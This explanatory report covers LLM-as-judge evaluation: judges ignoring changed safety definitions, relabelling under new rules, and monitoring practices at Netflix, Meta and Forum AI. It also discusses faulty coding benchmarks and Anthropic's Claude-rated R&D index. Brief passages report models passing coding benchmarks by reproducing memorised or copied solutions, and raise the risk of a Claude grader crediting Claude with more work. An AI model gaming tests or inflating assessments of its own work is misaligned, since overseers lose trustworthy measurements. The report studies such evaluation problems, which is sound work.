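
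The researchers compared a standard definition of unsafe content with two variants. The first made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The second made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual prompts, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to match the new definitions, but they changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

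Removing the definition from the prompt barely affected accuracy under the standard rule. A judge can therefore agree well with people without using the written criteria, because its training has already taught it a similar standard. An evaluator who validates the judge only under the standard rule would not find out that it ignores the criteria until the rule changed. Accuracy did not reliably predict which judges would adapt to a changed rule.

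The judges could follow unfamiliar rules when these did not conflict with their training. Most made no mistakes when told to treat only ball sports as unsafe. But two of the three specialised safety judges did poorly on this test, and the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the text was harmful but unrelated to sport. In another test, Alloula and colleagues kept the two variant definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges then changed their answers more than twice as often, though still less often than the definitions required.

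New facts were easier to add to the judges than new rules. When the researchers gave the judges explanations of recent slang and events, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06, or about 10%. The shop's new refund period may be closer to a new fact than to a new rule, so it may be easier to add to a judge. The shop would still need labels made under the new policy to check this.

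### Telling a new rule from new wording

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that judges responded much more strongly to a change in strictness. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had followed a safety policy. One test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Another reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the same duties, scope, exceptions and threshold.

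Judges sometimes change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the last two columns subtract the rate at which this happens. A negative figure means rewording caused no extra changes.

| Judge | Changed under the lenient policy | Extra changes from all equivalent rewording | Extra changes from moving exceptions to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
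| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one changed from unsafe to safe, as they should. But at least some of the judges must have changed too few verdicts or too many, because their flip rates ranged from 32% to 70.5% for the same change of policy. The judges reacted much more strongly to real changes than to rewording, according to the figures in Weng and colleagues' paper, although the paper describes the two reactions as comparable in strength.

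The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of rule change. With a relaxed threshold, a judge applies a familiar idea of harm less strictly. This is easier than following a rule that contradicts what it has learned, such as one that calls self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. A team that changes its rule can't assume that its change will be the easier kind.

Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of changed verdicts came from equivalent rewording of clear cases, where no change was justified. Random changes alone would put about 30% in this group, because half of the main sample consisted of clear cases and three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, which is consistent with random changes and no extra effect from rewording.

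The safest edit for the shop is to change only the clause that has to change and keep the other clauses in the same order. The shop should also keep the rule's version number out of the judge's prompt. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit times to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Results from one policy don't carry over to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy and the most affected under a second.

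### Relabelling the seed set under a stricter rule

Suppose the shop decides that an answer must link to the policy it describes. In month one, people passed 160 of the 200 seed answers. They now recheck the same answers and fail 24 of the 160 for having no link. The pass rate falls from 80% to 68%, although no answer has changed.

The judge hasn't changed either, but it now looks worse. If it ignores links, it still passes 156 answers. These include about 122 of the 136 answers that are good under the new rule and 34 of the 64 that are bad. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but its specificity has fallen from 70% to 47% and its J from 0.60 to 0.37. An evaluator who kept using the old seed labels would report 80%, while PPI with the new labels would give 68%. Any fixed anchors need new labels too. Otherwise, the gap between the judge and the human labels would jump by 12 points, which would look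 like judge drift.

Labelling the same answers under both the old and new rules keeps pass rates comparable over time. Suppose 80% of month-one answers passed under the old rule, and 68% pass when relabelled under the new one. People then label a random sample of 200 month-two answers under the new rule, and 64% pass. Comparing this with the original 80% would show a fall of 16 points, but the rule change accounts for 12 of those points and the chatbot for at most four. The 95% margin of error on the four-point fall is about nine points, so the chatbot may not have got worse at all.

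Labelling the same answers under both rules also makes the effect of the rule easier to measure. With 200 answers labelled this way, the 12-point effect has a margin of error of 4.5 points. With a separate sample of 200 answers for each rule, the margin would be 8.5 points, and the study would need twice as many answers. Labelling 50 answers under both rules would give a margin of about 9 points.

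The same people should give both labels at about the same time. If the shop compared new labels with year-old ones, the difference could reflect criteria drift as well as the new rule. This rule only adds a requirement, so it can't turn a fail into a pass, and the shop could save work by checking only the 160 passes. But it would then miss any old fails that its labellers would now pass for other reasons. If a rule becomes stricter on one subject and more lenient on another, as in Alloula and colleagues' first variant, people have to check every answer.

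The shop needs some answers with both labels from each period it wants to compare. It should not subtract 12 points from every old pass rate, because the new rule's effect can vary. The 24 affected answers were 15% of the passes. In a month when the old rule passed only 60% of answers, losing the same share of passes would lower the rate by nine points. If a new chatbot always added links, the new rule would have no effect.

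ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks that Weng and colleagues used, applies this approach to AI agents. It has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard for 1,476 records of agents' behaviour, and the two labels differ for about 10% of the records. An evaluator can use such data to check a judge's verdicts under each standard, and to see whether the judge's verdicts change between standards on the same records as the human labels.

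### When to retire old labels

Labels made under the old rule are still correct for that rule, so the shop should add the new labels beside them and record which version of the rule each label follows. An answer that gave the refund period as 30 days was right when the customer read it. It should stay a pass in a report on that month, but it should be marked as a fail in a seed set that tests whether the judge applies the new policy.

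Once the new rule applies, the shop has to stop using the old labels to correct or train the judge. It can relabel some of the old answers, but for others the information needed may be missing. For example, if the new rule requires an answer to match the document that the chatbot found, and the shop stored only the answer, people can't apply the rule. Similarly, a finished program may not show how the model found the solution, so people may not be able to tell whether the model cheated. If the answers with missing information differ from the rest, dropping them biases the seed set, and the shop needs a new random sample.

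The old rule may be impossible to recover, for example because the labellers developed it while grading and never wrote it down. People then can't label new answers under it, so the team can compare the periods before and after the change only by relabelling old answers under the new rule. If it can't do that either, it should start a new series and clearly mark where it begins.

If the shop has also replaced its chatbot since month one, it needs new seed answers as well as new labels.

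## Reports from evaluation systems in use

Some organisations have people label new outputs every week so that they don't have to start over. Their papers describe how they do this on real traffic.

### Weekly checks at Netflix

Netflix has tested short messages that explain why its app recommends a title, for example because it resembles a film the viewer has watched. According to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, too many for people to check. Three automated judges, one for each compulsory criterion, passed or failed every explanation. If an explanation failed, the writing model received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. Netflix dropped any explanation that still failed, but more than 75% passed.

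Each week, Netflix sampled about 300 explanations from three groups: those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those it dropped. It oversampled newer titles because drift seemed most likely there. At least three trained raters labelled each explanation, and Netflix treated the majority label as correct.

Netflix then compared the judge with the raters, scoring both against the majority labels. An alert goes off unless

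judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The rule applies to sensitivity, specificity and the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason people do. Netflix checks the whole sample and the newly added titles separately.

Suppose the shop adopted this rule, and its three labellers had specificities of 88%, 80% and 72%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is 8 points, so the judge needs at least 64%. Its 70% is enough. If the labellers scored 82%, 80% and 78% the next week, the minimum would rise to 76% and the same judge would set off an alert. Netflix wants the accepted range to widen when people also find the outputs hard to judge. But vague guidelines also make labellers disagree, which makes the alert less sensitive. With only three labellers, chance alone can make the measured standard deviation anywhere from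 a sixth of its true value to nearly double.

An alert triggers retuning of the judge's rubric, the written criteria in its prompt. A language model reads cases where the judge and people gave different labels, or where both failed an explanation for different reasons, and proposes changes. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. The changes are based on human labels and reasons, so the process does not train the judge on its own verdicts.

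No alert went off during a five-week online test with tens of millions of members, so Netflix never retuned the judges and has tested the retuning step only offline. Three judges, three measures and two samples allow up to 18 comparisons a week, or 90 over the test. The lack of alerts suggests that the judges scored well above the minimum or that the minimum was low. The paper does not give the weekly scores that would show which.

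The raters also noticed problems that did not show up in the scores. Some explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. Others compared stand-up specials that shared a few descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such problems recur, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both raters and judges. The paper doesn't mention relabelling older examples under the revised guidelines, which Netflix would need to do to compare scores from before and after a revision.

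### Blind review and repeated audits at Meta

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates AI agents that talk to customers on behalf of businesses. The judges read each business's facts and procedures, because a promise of three-day delivery may be right for one business and wrong for another. They also separate agent failures from cases where the business never supplied the information.

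People review a sample of conversations as follows:

1. The judge and a first reviewer label each conversation independently.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer reads both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

The best reviewers can focus on conversations where the judge and the first reviewer disagree, but a mistake that both make can become the final label. If a judge errs on 14% of pass/fail labels and a reviewer errs independently on 10%, they agree on a wrong label 1.4% of the time. The share is higher if they tend to err on the same conversations.

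A disagreement can lead Meta to correct a reviewer, revise the guidelines or improve the judge. Meta's decisions on these disagreements also supply new reference labels. To test reviewers, Meta hides conversations with known labels among their ordinary work. It keeps a separate fixed set for testing new versions of the judge. Regular tests led to more than 70 changes in reviewers' assignments. On one product, an investigation led to the human process catching 80% of failed conversations, up from 58%.

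Meta's main measure of the judge is Youden's J, which Collot and colleagues also recommend for comparing rates. It rose over four audits:

| Audit | Failures of the agent | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human comparison at the fourth audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The judges had been in use for over a year before the first audit, and measurements of their individual parts looked acceptable. But their J was near zero, so they could not have tracked changes in the rate of agent failures.

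Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for J. If each audit had covered 50 conversations with an agent failure and 150 without, J would have had a margin of error of about 0.15. Chance could then explain the rise from 0.22 to 0.33, but not the rise from −0.02 to 0.55.

The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Meta changed its guidelines, judges, reviewer training and audit samples during the same period, and experts revised some of the reference labels. Because the reviewers who settle disputes read the judge's reasoning, the reference labels may also have moved closer to the judge's. In a separate daily series, the judge's scores rose for four and a half months and then levelled off for ten weeks. After that, the human reviewers' labels always matched the audit labels. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not that the reviewers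 made no errors.

They also compared people and judges working together with each working alone. For one agent, the combined process labelled 82% of conversations correctly, compared with 76% for the judge and 68% for people. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 78 conversations, which would mean the combined process labelled five more conversations correctly than the judge did.

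### A human standard that stays fixed

Netflix and Meta both revise their human standards as they learn more. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) work at Forum AI, which evaluates how AI models handle news. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they revise their standards only before tuning the judge. Senior experts write the standards, and other experts apply them to real answers. If those experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises it. Once the labelling rules are final, they change only the judge, until its agreement with the experts stops improving or matches the experts' agreement with each other.

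This one-directional calibration prevents a team from raising agreement by moving the human standard towards the judge's. It does not help when the standard goes out of date, as the shop's refund rule did. Forum AI plans to keep about 65% of its test prompts the same between evaluations and refresh the rest, which adds new subjects but does not update the standards.

The team required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 between experts and an F1 score above 0.70 for the judge:

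| Standard | Alpha between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

Every interval except the first includes 0.67, so these test sets of about 100 to 160 items cannot show whether experts meet the requirement on the other three standards. The judge's F1 scores have no intervals. Each score measures the judge's agreement with a single final label, which a senior expert chose when the two experts disagreed.

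Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design source-quality judges without expert standards or labels. The expert-guided judge identified problem sources much more reliably, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. This comparison supports using expert knowledge but does not test whether keeping the standard fixed is better than revising it. The paper presents the system as a proof of concept and gives no results from monitoring live traffic.

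### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

Labels can also be wrong when no judge is involved. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, a model changes the code and fixed tests check whether the change works. Unlike a language-model judge, the tests run the code and normally give the same result every time, so they do not drift. But a test that requires a particular function name rejects correct solutions that use another, which lowers sensitivity. A test that checks too little accepts incomplete solutions, which lowers specificity.

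OpenAI published the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). This rate can't be applied to the whole set because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. The 82 problems are 16% of the full set, and the share of flawed problems is higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed.

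The flaws mattered more as models improved. The best score at the time, 80.9%, corresponds to about 96 failures, and flawed problems could account for a large share of them. When models failed most problems, the same flaws would have affected the ranking much less.

Some passes were misleading too. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems, which indicates that it had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it may have relied on memory rather than programming skill to do so.

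OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two reviews:

- AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set.
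- Five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If a tenth of those tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to about 40%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same gap in coverage.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, some of which have tests that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

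### An index that Claude rates

Anthropic uses its Claude models to rate how much of its AI research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working alone). At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

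*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

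Neither the 26% nor the February figure measures how often people would give the same tasks the same level. The low February figure is still somewhat reassuring, because if the grader rated less than 1% of that month's work at level 4, it can't have wrongly given that rating to much more than 1% of the work that belonged at other levels. If its error rates were the same in August, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the true level 4 share for that month at 25% or more.

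That conclusion depends on error rates staying the same. If different versions of Claude rated the two months, judge drift could explain part of the rise. Even if one version rated both, it might credit Claude with more of the work because Claude had written more of the records by August. A change in the mix of tasks could also affect the index. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that Anthropic compared July's tasks with January's and found that people were not doing more entirely new tasks. People could test for the first two effects by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

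Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measures. METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can add, although it covers more than the index. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

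Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Human ratings would also need to be checked. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

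### How the routines compare with the experiments

Fresh human labels have the strongest support of these practices. But Netflix's sample favours new titles, so the labels need weights to represent the whole stream. If the sample also overrepresents dropped explanations, unweighted labels would raise the judge's apparent specificity, as they did in the shop example, without raising the raters'.

The comparison also slightly favours the raters, since each one helps decide the majority label. If three raters and the judge are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, each rater matches the majority 91% of the time and the judge 88%.

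Netflix's alarm compares one week's score with a threshold without accounting for the uncertainty in either. Suppose the threshold is a specificity of 64% and people find 60 bad outputs each week. A judge with a true specificity of 70% would fall below the threshold by chance about one week in six, and would have a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 13 weeks. A judge whose true specificity had dropped to 60% would still score above the threshold about one week in four. An interval for the judge's score would show how uncertain one week's result is, and an anytime-valid test would control false alarms across weeks.

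Netflix also treats a lasting fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the writing model has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. Li's experiments show that a stricter judge produces the same fall, so this inference is unsafe. Meta's fixed expert set would help distinguish the two causes only if Meta re-scored it between judge releases as well as at each release.

Reusing stored judge scores is efficient but makes judge drift harder to see. Saberidokht explains in *From weeks to a day* that Airbnb stores each judge score and reuses it when the same output appears again with the same judge settings. Without stored scores, one judge's results moved by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real improvements Airbnb was looking for were often only 1% to 3%. Stored scores make results repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. If a supplier updated the judge without changing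 its name, old outputs would keep their old scores and only new outputs would get the new judge's scores. The resulting shift in scores would look like a change in the product. Evaluators who store scores therefore have to bypass them when re-scoring anchors.

*The Lifecycle* describes collecting at least three human ratings for each of 300 explanations a week, or at least 900 ratings in total. Running the models also costs a few thousand dollars a week. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, a practitioner's guide, likewise advises teams to keep sampling and labelling outputs after they automate, but it reports no data on how much this helps.

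None of the deployed systems has a comparison that isolates the benefit of keeping labels current. Netflix members who saw explanations had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play than members who saw none, but all the explanations came from the same monitored system. Meta had no control group. The companies also choose what to publish. Meta disclosed a judge that was no better than chance and OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation, but an organisation that did not notice its checks had failed could not report the failure. A company could make the missing comparison by updating the judge for a random half of its traffic, leaving it unchanged for the other half, and having people label a random sample from each without knowing which half it came from.
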